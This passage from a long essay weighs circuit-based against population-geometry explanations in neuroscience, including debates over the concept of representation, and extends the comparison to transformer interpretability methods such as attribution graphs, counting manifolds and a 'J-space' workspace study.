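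The finger model partly passes this test. If an experimenter makes someone move their fingers faster, the anti-phase pattern breaks down, as the model predicts. But in a passage that Zednik quotes, Craver objects that such models can be used to answer only some questions about what would have happened otherwise, and that they don't specify the conditions under which their own equations would stop holding. The finger model cannot predict, for instance, what would happen if an injury cut the connections between the two halves of the brain. By this test, how much a model explains depends on which changes it covers.

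### One planned reach, four standards

Consider a monkey that sees a target, waits for a signal and then reaches. The state of its motor cortex moves to a preparatory region during the wait and then follows the rotating path described earlier. Favela (2020), in *The dynamical renaissance in neuroscience*, gives the general form of a dynamical model for this:

$$\tau\frac{dr}{dt} = h(r) + u(t)$$

Here $r$ contains the firing rates of the whole population, $h$ is the effect of the local circuitry, and $u$ is input from elsewhere. Further circuits turn $r$ into muscle activity.

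Kaplan's minimal requirement is easy to meet, since the entries of $r$ are the firing rates of real neurons. It may be too easy, because a researcher can fit almost any curve to the recordings and label it "local circuitry". A more demanding mechanist would ask which connections produce $h$ and where $u$ comes from. These questions are harder to answer if the model uses a few principal components in place of $r$, because each component mixes many neurons. Langdon and Engel's latent circuits show that researchers can sometimes answer them, at least in artificial networks whose connections they know.

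For a dynamicist like Chemero or Silberstein, the equation has to make accurate predictions to count as an explanation. A researcher could fit it to some reaches, then use the neural state at the go signal to predict the neural path and arm movement in other reaches, including ones disturbed partway through.

Ross's kind of explanation needs more than one animal. In the best-known study of these rotations, Churchland and colleagues recorded from four monkeys, whose brains certainly differed in their wiring. An explanation of why their plots look similar would be a derivation showing that circuits of a certain kind all reduce to the same rotation, whatever their other differences.

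An interventionist would change the state during the wait and see whether the reach changes as predicted, but no experimenter can change the state without changing the activity of neurons. Suppose the planned direction depends on the average of two firing rates. The patterns (30, 10) and (10, 30) both have an average of 20. If only the average matters, pushing the neurons into either pattern should lead to the same reach. If the reaches differ, the average leaves out something that matters, such as which neuron connects to which muscle, and this would count against a Hopfieldian explanation based on the average.

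### Dynamics with and without representations

A model could meet any of these standards without positing representations. The relative phase in the finger model does not stand for something else, and neither do the variables in a model of a pendulum. So whether dynamical explanations need mechanisms is a separate question from whether they need representations. Bechtel (1998) treated the two separately in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. He argued that dynamicists were wrong to claim they had eliminated internal stand-ins for things outside the system, but he accepted that some of their explanations are closer to covering laws than to mechanisms.

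Favela takes no side on mechanisms in his paper and argues that neuroscientists can explain reaching without representations. Like Churchland and colleagues, he holds that motor cortex generates a pattern that drives the muscles, rather than encoding the details of the movement neuron by neuron. His main evidence is the rotations they found, which do not depict the path of the arm.

Barack and Krakauer do not count the rotations as representations either, but they do count the preparatory state before the movement. Favela describes the preparatory states as statistically the same for the various reaches. If they were exactly the same, the arm would always move the same way unless later input differed. If the states depend on the target, one could still compare them to the starting angle of a pendulum, which determines the swing but does not represent it.

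The comparison with a pendulum works less well for errors, because a monkey can plan a reach to the wrong target, while a pendulum has no wrong starting angle. In the version of the task that Favela describes, the monkey also has to reach for the spot where a target used to be. A dynamicist can explain how the arm came to move without mentioning content, by saying that the target pushed the neural state into a certain region and the state stayed there. But to count the reach as a mistake, one has to compare the state with the place it was supposed to represent.

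Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, suggests a way to keep using the word "representation" without deciding what representation is. Someone who found a strange computer on a beach might treat its electrical signals as 1s and 0s, because they could then use logic to model how its circuits affect one another. Similarly, a researcher who treats the preparatory state as standing for a target can guess that neighbouring targets will have neighbouring states. The guess is useful whether or not the state has a special property of being about the target.

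That would satisfy many neuroscientists but not Barack and Krakauer. They define cognition as computation over representations, so if calling the preparatory state a representation is merely useful, calling planning cognition is too. Favela takes a moderate view of representations in neuroscience: "Not eliminated, but not absolutely necessary either." He mentions models that are both dynamical and representational, and says that some of Krakauer's earlier research on movement could be seen as lying between the two approaches. A successful dynamical model of reaching would thus support the Hopfieldian claim that movement through a neural space can explain behaviour, but we would need separate evidence to determine whether regions of that space have content.

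## What do neuroscientists think the distinction settles?

Since 2021, researchers including Barack and Krakauer have debated whether anyone has to choose between the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views, whether the concept of "representation" is clear enough to support the Hopfieldian view, and what evidence could decide the matter. Krakauer now seems to doubt that any description of neural activity, including a Hopfieldian one, will explain thought.

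### Is it a real choice?

In August 2023, the CCN conference held a workshop on reconciling the two views. Barack and Krakauer took part, as did Tatiana Engel, who, together with Langdon and Genkin, argued that manifolds and circuits belong in one account. The CCN abstract left open whether the views could merge, whether the Hopfieldian view should absorb the Sherringtonian one, or whether they should stay separate and complement each other. According to the abstract, the Hopfieldian view had yet to incorporate the different functions of distinct cell types, the origin and computational benefits of tuning curves, and the mechanisms, such as circuits, that produce representational spaces.

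Barack and Krakauer could treat those mechanisms as second-level explainers, but tuning curves are harder to dismiss. Suppose one neuron signals the speed of a dot and another signals its brightness. If the first neuron instead carried the sum of the two signals and the second carried their difference, neither would be tuned to speed or brightness alone. The relative distances between the population's states would stay the same, and so would its geometry. If the brain favours one arrangement over the other, the geometry cannot explain why.

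The Transmitter's essay on manifolds gives a reason to call the choice false. A neuron receives almost all its input from other neurons and sends almost all its output to them, so its activity makes most sense in relation to theirs. The essay argues that a list of neurons is as poor a summary of what a brain is doing as a definition of each word would be of an article. This is a fair objection to studying neurons one at a time, but the comparison does not favour spaces over circuits, because the connections between neurons are more like grammar than words.

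Krakauer has since questioned neural explanations of thought in general. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, a podcast discussion, Middlebrooks (2025) suggested to him that line attractors bring neuroscience closer to explaining decisions. A line attractor is a row of stable states along which a network can accumulate evidence. Krakauer agreed up to a point, but objected that the animal makes the decision, not the line attractor.

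Krakauer also mentioned a study that found a neural geometry for switching between two contexts. People could set up this geometry after about a minute of instruction, without the thousands of training trials one might expect. Krakauer finds the result beautiful, but he thinks the geometry results from the person's understanding of the task. He says it is completely unknown how that understanding produces the geometry.

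In a more recent interview with Rutt, *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer contrasts thought with the stretch reflex. One can draw the reflex on a whiteboard as a circuit in which sensory fibres detect a muscle stretching and excite motor neurons in the spinal cord, which make the muscle contract. Krakauer doubts that a similar diagram will ever explain why someone understands the word "justice". Neuroscientists may learn which parts of the brain this understanding requires and still have to explain it in psychological terms. He compares this to Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof one can understand without knowing anything about Andrew Wiles's brain.

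This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper, which made properties of neural spaces the first-level explainers of cognition. The two would be consistent if the representational space belonged to a psychological theory and the neural manifold only implemented it. Krakauer does not say this in either discussion, and this reading would weaken the claim that recordings of neural populations reveal the explanation directly.

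### Is "representation" clear enough?

The Hopfieldian view explains cognition in terms of representational spaces, so it depends on a usable concept of representation. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed researchers to see whether they share one. They sent 14,338 emails and advertised the survey online, and 736 people completed it. An overwhelming majority of the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers said that cognition involves representations.

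Participants read about experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures of faces. On a seven-point scale, they rated whether the activity represented the faces, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them or processed them. There were four studies:

| What the participants read | What Favela and Machery found |
|---|---|
| Either a single neuron or a whole brain area responded to faces | It made very little difference to the ratings |
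| The area responded only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" if it responded only to faces; for neuroscientists the effect was too small to be clear |
| The area's activity only correlated with faces, or the area was also part of a wider network | No detectable effect on "represents" |
| The area usually responded to faces but once responded to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation |

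Neuroscientists and psychologists surveyed by Favela and Machery readily accepted the terms "responds to" and "processes". For "represents", their answers averaged close to "neither agree nor disagree", and clustered around that midpoint rather than splitting into two opposing camps. *The Untenable Status Quo*, the 2022 preprint of the paper, called the use of the concept "unclear and confused". The published version suggests more cautiously that the concept may be imprecise.

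The comparison between a neuron and a brain area comes closest to the dispute between the two views, and it suggests that the ordinary concept of representation applies equally well at both scales. But responding to faces is a property of the whole area, and participants were not asked about regions of a state space or movement through it.

A neutral answer could also be correct. Under Barack and Krakauer's strict notion of representation, neural activity that represents a face must be able to occur without the face. Observing the activity while a face is in view does not establish this, so a careful reader would withhold judgement. Rosa Cao, a philosopher who trained as a neuroscientist, objected that researchers use the word "representation" confidently in ways the survey did not capture. Richmond (2023) argued in a commentary that Favela and Machery drew their conclusion too early, because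 they assumed that a scientific concept of representation has to separate representational from non-representational neural activity.

### Should neuroscientists tidy up the word?

Favela and Machery originally suggested three responses to their findings: reform the concept of representation, eliminate it, or explain why it is imprecise. They later took more interest in the third. In their *Reply to Inês Hipólito*, they consider whether imprecision is a virtue because it lets a concept spread between disciplines. Favela's example is "gene", whose loose meaning may help molecular and behavioural biologists talk to one another. Machery now thinks that loose concepts help science progress and that attempts to reform them rarely last, but Favela would prefer to drop "representation" altogether.

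In the discussion that Middlebrooks hosted, the philosopher Frances Egan said that when neuroscientists call activity a representation, they mostly mean that it correlates with something or carries information about it. In her view, the term lets them connect this causal account to the ability they want to explain. For example, saying that one state in a frog's visual system represents a fly picks out the part of a complicated causal chain that matters for catching flies. It also lets researchers describe the state as accurate or inaccurate. Machery replied that if neuroscientists meant only a causal relation, they should have accepted "represents" as readily as "responds to" in the survey, but they did not.

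Cao would let each field keep its own meaning of "representation." Neuroscientists who study neural systems often use the word for the current pattern or shape of neural activity, while people from computer science may use it for anything that carries information about a stimulus. She sees a problem only when someone shifts from one meaning to another and claims to have explained a thought by finding a correlation.

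Krakauer thinks this slide is hard to avoid as long as both meanings share a word. He pointed out that Sherrington rarely used "represent" when he wrote about the stretch reflex. A neuroscientist who finds the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex is more likely to use it, because the task is more cognitive. Machery noted that analysing the language of published papers could test this claim. Krakauer wants to keep the word for mental abilities such as imagining a shape and changing it, which brain injuries can selectively destroy. He believes these abilities will one day have a neural explanation, but he doubts that it will consist of neural activity that carries information about the world or mirrors its structure.

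He also said that a stored memory becomes a representation only when someone uses it. A pattern stored in the connections of a Hopfield network would then not be a representation until the network's activity settled on it. Cao thought that information stored in a standard format, ready for retrieval, should count too. Machery added that a map of Paris is still a map even if he buries it in his garden. Krakauer accepted this for paper maps, but not for memories. If he is right, neuroscientists cannot show that a region of state space is a representation just by showing that the network could reach it.

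### Four measures of a representation

Barack took part in a more constructive attempt to clarify the concept. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, a paper that *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* published in 2026, set out four relations that neuroscientists look for when they claim that a neural response represents something. They illustrate these with a person who sees an apple and decides whether to eat it. Let $s$ be the apple's ripeness, $n$ its colour and $r$ the neural response. The first three relations are

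$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}, \qquad \text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n;r \mid s)}{H(r \mid s)}$$

$H$ is the uncertainty about a variable, and $I$ is how much learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. The bar means "given that we already know". Sensitivity is high if we can tell the ripeness from the response. Specificity is high if ripeness accounts for most of the variation in the response. Invariance is high if colour makes no further difference to the response once we know the ripeness.

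Suppose ripe red, ripe green, unripe red and unripe green apples are equally common. The table gives the scores for four possible responses, along with the sensitivity to ripeness when the colour is already known.

| Response | Sensitivity | Specificity | Invariance to colour | Sensitivity, colour known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 20 spikes per second if unripe, 30 or 40 if ripe, with the higher rate of each pair for red apples | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
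| The same rates, but chance decides between the two in each pair | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| High for red apples, low for green ones | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High for apples that are either ripe or red but not both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If an experimenter used only ripe red apples and unripe green ones, the third response would score 1 for sensitivity to ripeness, although it depends only on colour. The fourth is the exclusive-or from the monkey's bar-release task. By itself it gives no information about either ripeness or colour, but once one is known, it determines the other. Pohl and colleagues conclude that such a response represents the exclusive-or of the two features. Testing each feature separately would miss this, which is one reason mixed selectivity is hard to detect that way.

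The fourth relation, functionality, means that the brain uses the information in the response. The best evidence for it comes from changing the response directly and seeing what happens downstream.

These measures can give different results for single neurons and for populations. In the primary visual cortex, individual neurons' responses change with the contrast of an image, but a decoder can read the orientation of a line from the population regardless of contrast. This is a reason to study populations, and a Sherringtonian can accept it.

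Pohl and colleagues believe that neuroscientists already agree implicitly on what characterises a representation. The survey gives some reason for doubt, since telling neuroscientists that an area was part of a wider network did not make them more willing to say "represents". But the survey respondents were judging a short description of one experiment, while Pohl and colleagues looked at mature lines of research with many experiments behind them.

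The measures are also less demanding than the strict notion of representation from 2021. Pohl and colleagues mainly discuss representations that carry information about the state of the world, and leave out imagination, hypothetical reasoning and goals, where a representation most clearly occurs without its usual cause. A response could therefore do well on all four measures without any evidence that it could take part in planning a trip or remembering a holiday. A Hopfieldian can use the framework to test whether a population represents something in view, but needs further evidence for the harder claim about thought.

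### What evidence would decide?

The organisers of the CCN workshop proposed an agenda in which researchers would specify the models and analyses that each view implies, then identify the kinds of circuit that suit one view or the other. Among the networks discussed earlier, for example, a population description suits the rank-one network better than the small ring attractor, because the rank-one network's memory can survive extensive rewiring, while the ring attractor needs exact connection strengths.

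Pohl and colleagues particularly value experiments that change neural activity while keeping the stimulus and task the same. In the moving-dots task, stimulating neurons in area MT biased monkeys towards reporting the direction those neurons preferred, while stimulating LIP changed how quickly the monkeys reported a direction. These results are good evidence that the two areas contribute differently to the decision. But a Sherringtonian would expect them from the chain of connections and a Hopfieldian from shifting the population's state, so they don't favor either view. The experiment suggested earlier for the planned reach would be more useful, because it would produce the same position in the neural space with different sets of cells.

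Another useful test would be to record neurons and then map the connections among them. Langdon and Engel could compare their latent circuits with real connections only in artificial networks. A map of the recorded neurons would allow the same comparison in an animal, and show whether the inferred inhibition between task variables exists in its synapses. Researchers could also use the map to find out how cell types contribute to a neural space, which the workshop's organisers listed as a gap.

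Krakauer warns against expecting a wiring diagram to produce explanations by itself. He told Rutt that researchers have the complete wiring of the worm *C. elegans* and still cannot predict its behaviour well. He compares such a diagram to a library, which is most useful to someone who arrives with a question, as the researchers who studied the fly's compass did.

He would start with behaviour and the algorithms that could produce it, then use neural data to choose between those algorithms. For example, an animal could locate a sound by a spatial method or by one based on timing, and recordings could show which it uses. The result would be a theory of what the animal computes, which might describe a circuit, a space or neither.

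Cao and Machery want more than correlations between the levels. Cao would look for changes to neurons that make specific differences to a mental ability. Krakauer, who treats stroke patients, agreed that such changes establish a cause but said that knowing which lesions destroy language explains little about how the brain computes it. Machery pointed to physics, where one can sometimes derive a large-scale model from a small-scale one under idealised assumptions, such as infinitely many particles. The derivation of the equation for $\kappa$ from the rank-one network is a small example of this in neuroscience.

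### What they leave open, and whether it extends to AI

According to both the workshop's organisers and The Transmitter's essay, the distinction settles that single-neuron responses are not enough to explain many cognitive abilities. Krakauer agrees. Nobody in these discussions denies that neurons and circuits produce the population's activity. The researchers leave open whether the two views will merge, when the details of a circuit matter, and whether a neural space can explain the content of a thought.

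No one in these discussions applies the distinction itself to AI systems. Pohl and colleagues come closest to extending their work to AI, calling their framework a natural starting point for comparing how researchers study representations in brains and in artificial networks. Their framework exposes a gap in the four tests that Zou and colleagues proposed. Checking whether a direction predicts honesty measures something like sensitivity, and adding or removing the direction tests functionality. None of the tests measures invariance, so a direction that mixes honesty with a friendly tone could pass them all.

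Pohl and colleagues are also sceptical of requiring in advance that a representation be readable by a linear decoder. They argue that the brain can compute with features that are not linearly decodable, so researchers should find out by experiment how complex its code is. By the same reasoning, failing to find a linear direction for a concept in a transformer would not show that the model lacks a representation of it.

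The others mostly comment on vocabulary. Cao observes that people call any activation in a deep network a representation. Favela worries that words like "representation" and "hallucination" encourage the public to attribute minds to systems that, in his view, do not think. Machery argues that ordinary computers have representations in their hardware, because a compiler translates each instruction of a program into machine code. That argument does not easily apply to a language model's concept of honesty, which nobody wrote as an instruction for a compiler to translate.

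Krakauer told Rutt that AI models are like a "new creature" for neuroscience and psychology to study, but he did not say that researchers should study them through population activity. Krakauer and Zou et al. both appeal to Anderson's "More Is Different" but draw different lessons from it. Zou et al. use it to move from neurons and circuits up to representations inside the network, while Krakauer uses it to argue that psychology has explanations of its own, which neural evidence can test but not replace. A researcher who followed his advice would first work out what a model does differently when it lies, then look for activity that could distinguish between rival accounts of how it lies.

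## Do methods for interpreting transformers divide along these lines?

Zou and colleagues assigned mechanistic interpretability to the Sherringtonian view and their own approach, representation engineering, to the Hopfieldian view. Both labels fit only partly. Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain a model by its connections, but the units they connect are now mostly patterns of population activity. Representation engineers study population activity, but their best-known methods look for a single direction in it, and a Hopfieldian explanation requires more than that. In some recent studies, researchers needed both a representational space and a circuit to explain one ability.

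### Why the nodes are no longer neurons

A circuit diagram with neurons as its nodes is easiest to read if each neuron stands for one thing. Superposition prevents this. Take a layer with two units that has to keep track of three features, A, B and C. Two directions at right angles would serve for two features. A third fits only if the directions overlap, for example at 120° to one another:

| Feature | Direction | Score when only A is present | Score when A and B are present |
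|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −1 |

The scores are dot products with the state, which is (1, 0) when only A is present. A later unit that ignores negative scores then recovers A exactly. When A and B occur together, both come out at half their true strength, so the scheme suits features that rarely occur together. But the first unit responds to all three features, so a diagram that used it as a node would not distinguish them.

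To separate the features, researchers train a second network, often called a dictionary, that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has an encoder, which measures how strongly the feature is present, and a decoder, which is the feature's direction in activation space.

A feature of this kind is a direction in the activity of a whole population. Zou and colleagues allow for such features in their definition of circuits, which mentions connections between "individual neurons or features". But when they compare the two traditions, they say that mechanistic interpretability takes individual neurons and their connections as its primary units, a description that had become too narrow. In Barack and Krakauer's terms, a network of features with weighted connections is still a Sherringtonian algorithm, but it departs from the Sherringtonian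 view at the implementational level, where they expect to find specific neurons.

### How to build an attribution graph

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, are a good example of this mixture. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used them to trace how an 18-layer language model arrives at its output on a given prompt. Building one takes five steps:

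1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary whose features read the residual stream at one layer and together approximate what the MLPs at that layer and later ones add to it.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, then put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. Wherever its output differs from theirs, add an "error node" that makes up the difference. Hold the attention patterns and scaling factors at the values they had in the original run.
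3. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on each later feature and on the logits, the scores that determine the next token.
4. Drop the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.
5. Change the value of some features in the original model and check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

Holding attention fixed makes the third step simple, because each effect is then linear. At a single token position, the effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

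$$a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ is its decoder and $e_t$ is the encoder of $t$. Let $e_t$ be (1, 0.5). A feature with an activation of 2 and a decoder of (0.6, 0.8) contributes 2 × 1 = 2. A second, with an activation of 1 and a decoder of (−1, 0), contributes −1. An error node that adds (0.4, 0.2) contributes 0.5. The total input to $t$ is 1.5, so $t$ becomes active. Without the first feature it would be −0.5, and $t$ would stay silent.

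This explanation of an output is Sherringtonian because it describes which nodes excite or inhibit which others. But $d_s \cdot e_t$ is a sum over all dimensions of the residual stream, and no single weight in the model corresponds to it. Langdon and Engel's latent circuits mix the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views in the same way.

Each graph covers only one prompt, and its error nodes stand for whatever the dictionary doesn't capture. Because attention is held fixed, the graph doesn't explain why each head attends to particular earlier tokens, which may be the most interesting part of the computation. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Researchers at several other organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since helped to replicate and extend the method, according to Neuronpedia,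 a website for exploring the internals of models.

### What a single direction leaves out

Linear Artificial Tomography, the main reading method of Zou and colleagues, gives a state's coordinate along only one direction per layer, which can miss a lot. For example, if the months are arranged on a circle, with January at 30°, February at 60° and so on, January and November have the same horizontal coordinate, 0.87. A method that read only this direction would confuse them. A single direction also works poorly for control. Moving two months later is a turn of 60°. It takes January from (0.87, 0.5) to March at (0, 1), a step of (−0.87, 0.5), and July from (−0.87, −0.5) to September at (0, −1), the opposite step. Adding a fixed vector to the state can't produce both steps, but a single rotation can.

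In 2024 Engels and colleagues found circles like this for the days of the week and the months of the year in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They found each circle by grouping related dictionary features, so it spanned several of them. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and moved the models' activity to another day's place on the circle. The answers tended to change accordingly, which is evidence that the models use the circle to answer.

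Later work found more complicated shapes. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes results from Modell and colleagues in which colours ordered by hue, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century lie on curves like the seam of a baseball. A curve that winds through a third dimension can keep neighbouring dates further apart than a flat circle, on which 365 dates would be about one degree apart and hard to distinguish. Other researchers found numbers arranged in a helix, which lets a model add them by rotating.

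### How a model decides where to break a line

Gurnee, Ameisen and their colleagues at Anthropic worked out both a geometry and much of the circuit behind it. They studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text that wraps at a fixed width. The model receives tokens with no indication of how many characters each contains, so it has to learn to count characters. In one prompt, the lines wrap at 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model correctly starts a new line.

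Gurnee and colleagues used an attribution graph to get a first outline of how the model predicts line breaks. Features for the current position and the width of the previous line activate features for the distance to the edge. Those combine with features for the planned next word to predict the line break. Ten features track position, each active over its own range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The researchers compare them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location.

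The researchers suspected that the features were approximating a curve because neighbouring features overlapped so regularly. They averaged the model's activity at each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components captured 95% of the variation between the averages. In this space the counts lie along a twisting curve, so the manifold has an intrinsic dimensionality of one and an embedding dimensionality of about six. A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so someone relying on it alone could easily have missed the curve and concluded that the model keeps its count along a straight line.

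The curve matters because of what the attention heads do with it. Certain "boundary heads" compare the count at the current token with the line width, which the model stores at the previous line break. A flat circle gives a simplified version. Let a count of $i$ lie at an angle of $2i$ degrees and a width of $w$ at $2w$ degrees. If the head turns the counts forward by 16° before comparing them, the match is

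$$\cos\left(2w - 2i - 16\right)$$

with the angle in degrees. For a width of 50 this reaches its maximum of 1 at a count of 42, and at a count of 12 it is only 0.5. For a width of 100 the maximum is at 92. One rotation therefore detects that eight characters remain, whatever the width. Had the model stored both quantities along straight lines, the head could only have multiplied them, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the edge.

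The real heads work on the more complicated curve in much the same way. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Inside a boundary head, the similarity is close to 1 at a small offset. A single head is not enough, because it can give similar outputs for different distances, as one does for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their sum distinguishes all the distances that matter. It then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so that a plane can separate most cases that need a line break from those that do not.

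The curve itself is also produced by several heads. Five heads in the first layer each produce activity close to a straight line, and the sum of their outputs is curved. Each head estimates the number of characters since the last line break from the number of tokens, at about four characters per token, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the second layer make this estimate more precise.

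In one test of the account, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count subspace, and the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. In another, they replaced the part of the activity that encoded 42 with the average for a different count, and the model's prediction about the line break changed too.

The third test started from attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break. Some of them also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that record changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted the break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The pairs that disrupted the prediction came mostly from code and tended to draw the heads' attention away.

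The space and the circuit therefore support different predictions. The curve is enough to predict the effect of changing the count from 42 to 30, but predicting the effect of "@@" requires knowing which heads build the count and what else they attend to. The rotation is a transformation between representational spaces, which is what a Hopfieldian means by computation. The weights of particular heads carry it out, much as offset connections turn the bump in the fly's ring circuit.

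Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone, but made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model does not cleanly represent. They learned what to look for by examining the features. They then used the geometry to replace many interacting features with a simpler description, which they describe as reducing a "complexity tax". They could do this because they already knew that the variable was a number. For the steps that involve the meaning of the next word, they had only the features to work with. They also did not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

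A follow-up study, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, also found features with hill-shaped responses to position in openly available models. A model's size alone did not determine how well it predicted line breaks. Automatically generated labels for these features often missed their role in counting, so interpreting a circuit from the labels on its nodes can mislead.

### A global workspace in a language model

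In July 2026 an overlapping group at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study of representations that a model can put into words. Their hypothesis came from global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read from. Gurnee and colleagues study this functional kind of access and take no position on whether models have experiences.

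The group's method, the Jacobian lens, starts from a small change to the residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and asks how the final layer would change as a result, at the same token and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the answer for one prompt. The researchers averaged it over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

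Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that converts the final layer into token scores gives one vector per vocabulary token. The vector for "spider" is the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output "spider" now or later. Attribution graphs also use derivatives of this kind, but for a single prompt. Similar mathematics can therefore produce either a diagram of connections or a set of directions.

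A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than its residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of these vectors can produce almost any state. The researchers define the "J-space" more narrowly, as the states that a few of the vectors, typically no more than 25, can produce with positive weights. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activity. Its contents were meaningful from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers.

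To test what the contents do, the researchers swapped one concept for another. They measured the state's coordinates along two token vectors, exchanged them and left everything else unchanged:

| Task | Swap | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Give the number of legs of the animal that spins webs | "spider" for "ant" | From 8 to 6 |
| Name the capital, language or continent of France | "France" for "China" | Changed to the answer for China |
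| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | "Spanish" for "French" | From García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
| Continue the same passage | "Spanish" for "French" | None: the model went on in Spanish |
| Give the length of a line of text | Numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties | From 46 to 65 |
| Continue the text with a line break in the right place | Numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties | None |

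These are the clearest examples, and the swap did not always work. On 50 questions that depend on an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider, it produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a test of whether one vector could work for many different questions, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps worked well for countries but poorly for number words.

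The researchers also tested whether any other direction that encodes the concept would work as well. They found a direction for each unstated concept without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space, swapping it changed the answer in only 6% of trials. As in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, share of variance was a poor predictor of importance.

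This is closer to a Hopfieldian explanation than a single honesty direction is. When the model calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 rising to the top at successive layers, so one can follow the state through the calculation. Some of the contents also come closer to Barack and Krakauer's strict notion of representation, in which a representation must be able to occur without its usual cause. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in its J-space, although neither word was in the prompt or the output.

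The strict notion also requires representations to combine systematically, and the evidence does not show that they do. The lens lists active concepts, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not how they relate. It could give the same list for "the dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the model may organise its workspace in ways the lens cannot detect.

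The study has other limits. The lens has a vector only for concepts that a single token can name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The researchers cannot make sense of some readouts. They do not know whether the early layers lack such contents or the lens fails to read them, and they have not found the mechanism that admits a concept to the J-space. A transformer also lacks the recurrent loops that, according to the theory, sustain the workspace in the brain.

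Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models. However, the group released its code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the work, reproduces a small example on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory, responded to the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had discussed it with one of its authors beforehand, and some of the findings were replies to their questions.

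The line-break results count against the idea that models use circuits for routine tasks and representational spaces for thought, which is roughly how Barack and Krakauer suggest the two views might divide the brain. Breaking lines is routine by the study's test, since the model does it without the J-space, but it depends on a curved manifold. Flexible reasoning also relies on specific connections. MLP layers amplify the lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and a small set of attention heads copies the vectors from one token position to others.

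### Does surviving the loss of a layer rule out circuits?

Zou and colleagues argue that networks are unlikely to be fully explicable by circuits "even in principle", because many networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers. They call this finding "incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of cognition" and say that it fits the Hopfieldian view better.

Zou and colleagues take their main evidence from image classifiers called ResNets, in which, as in a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector. In 2016 Veit and colleagues removed single layers from a ResNet and found that its accuracy barely changed. Zou and colleagues take this, along with similar results in language models, to mean that the layers gradually refine a shared representation. If ten layers each move the vector a little further towards the region for "cat", nine of them will probably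 get it close enough.

That Hopfieldian description is reasonable, but a ResNet's additive connections also explain why it survives losing a layer. When Veit and colleagues removed a layer from a network without these connections, its performance collapsed. In a ResNet, information can pass through each layer or skip it, so three layers offer eight paths from input to output, and removing one layer leaves four.

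Later research on language models found that some layers do more than carry on without the missing one. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported that when they disabled an attention layer, a later layer often changed its output to compensate. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. A circuit of two layers can do this. Let the first add $a = 3$ to the score of the correct answer, and let the second read that score and add

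$$b = \max(0,\; 3 - a)$$

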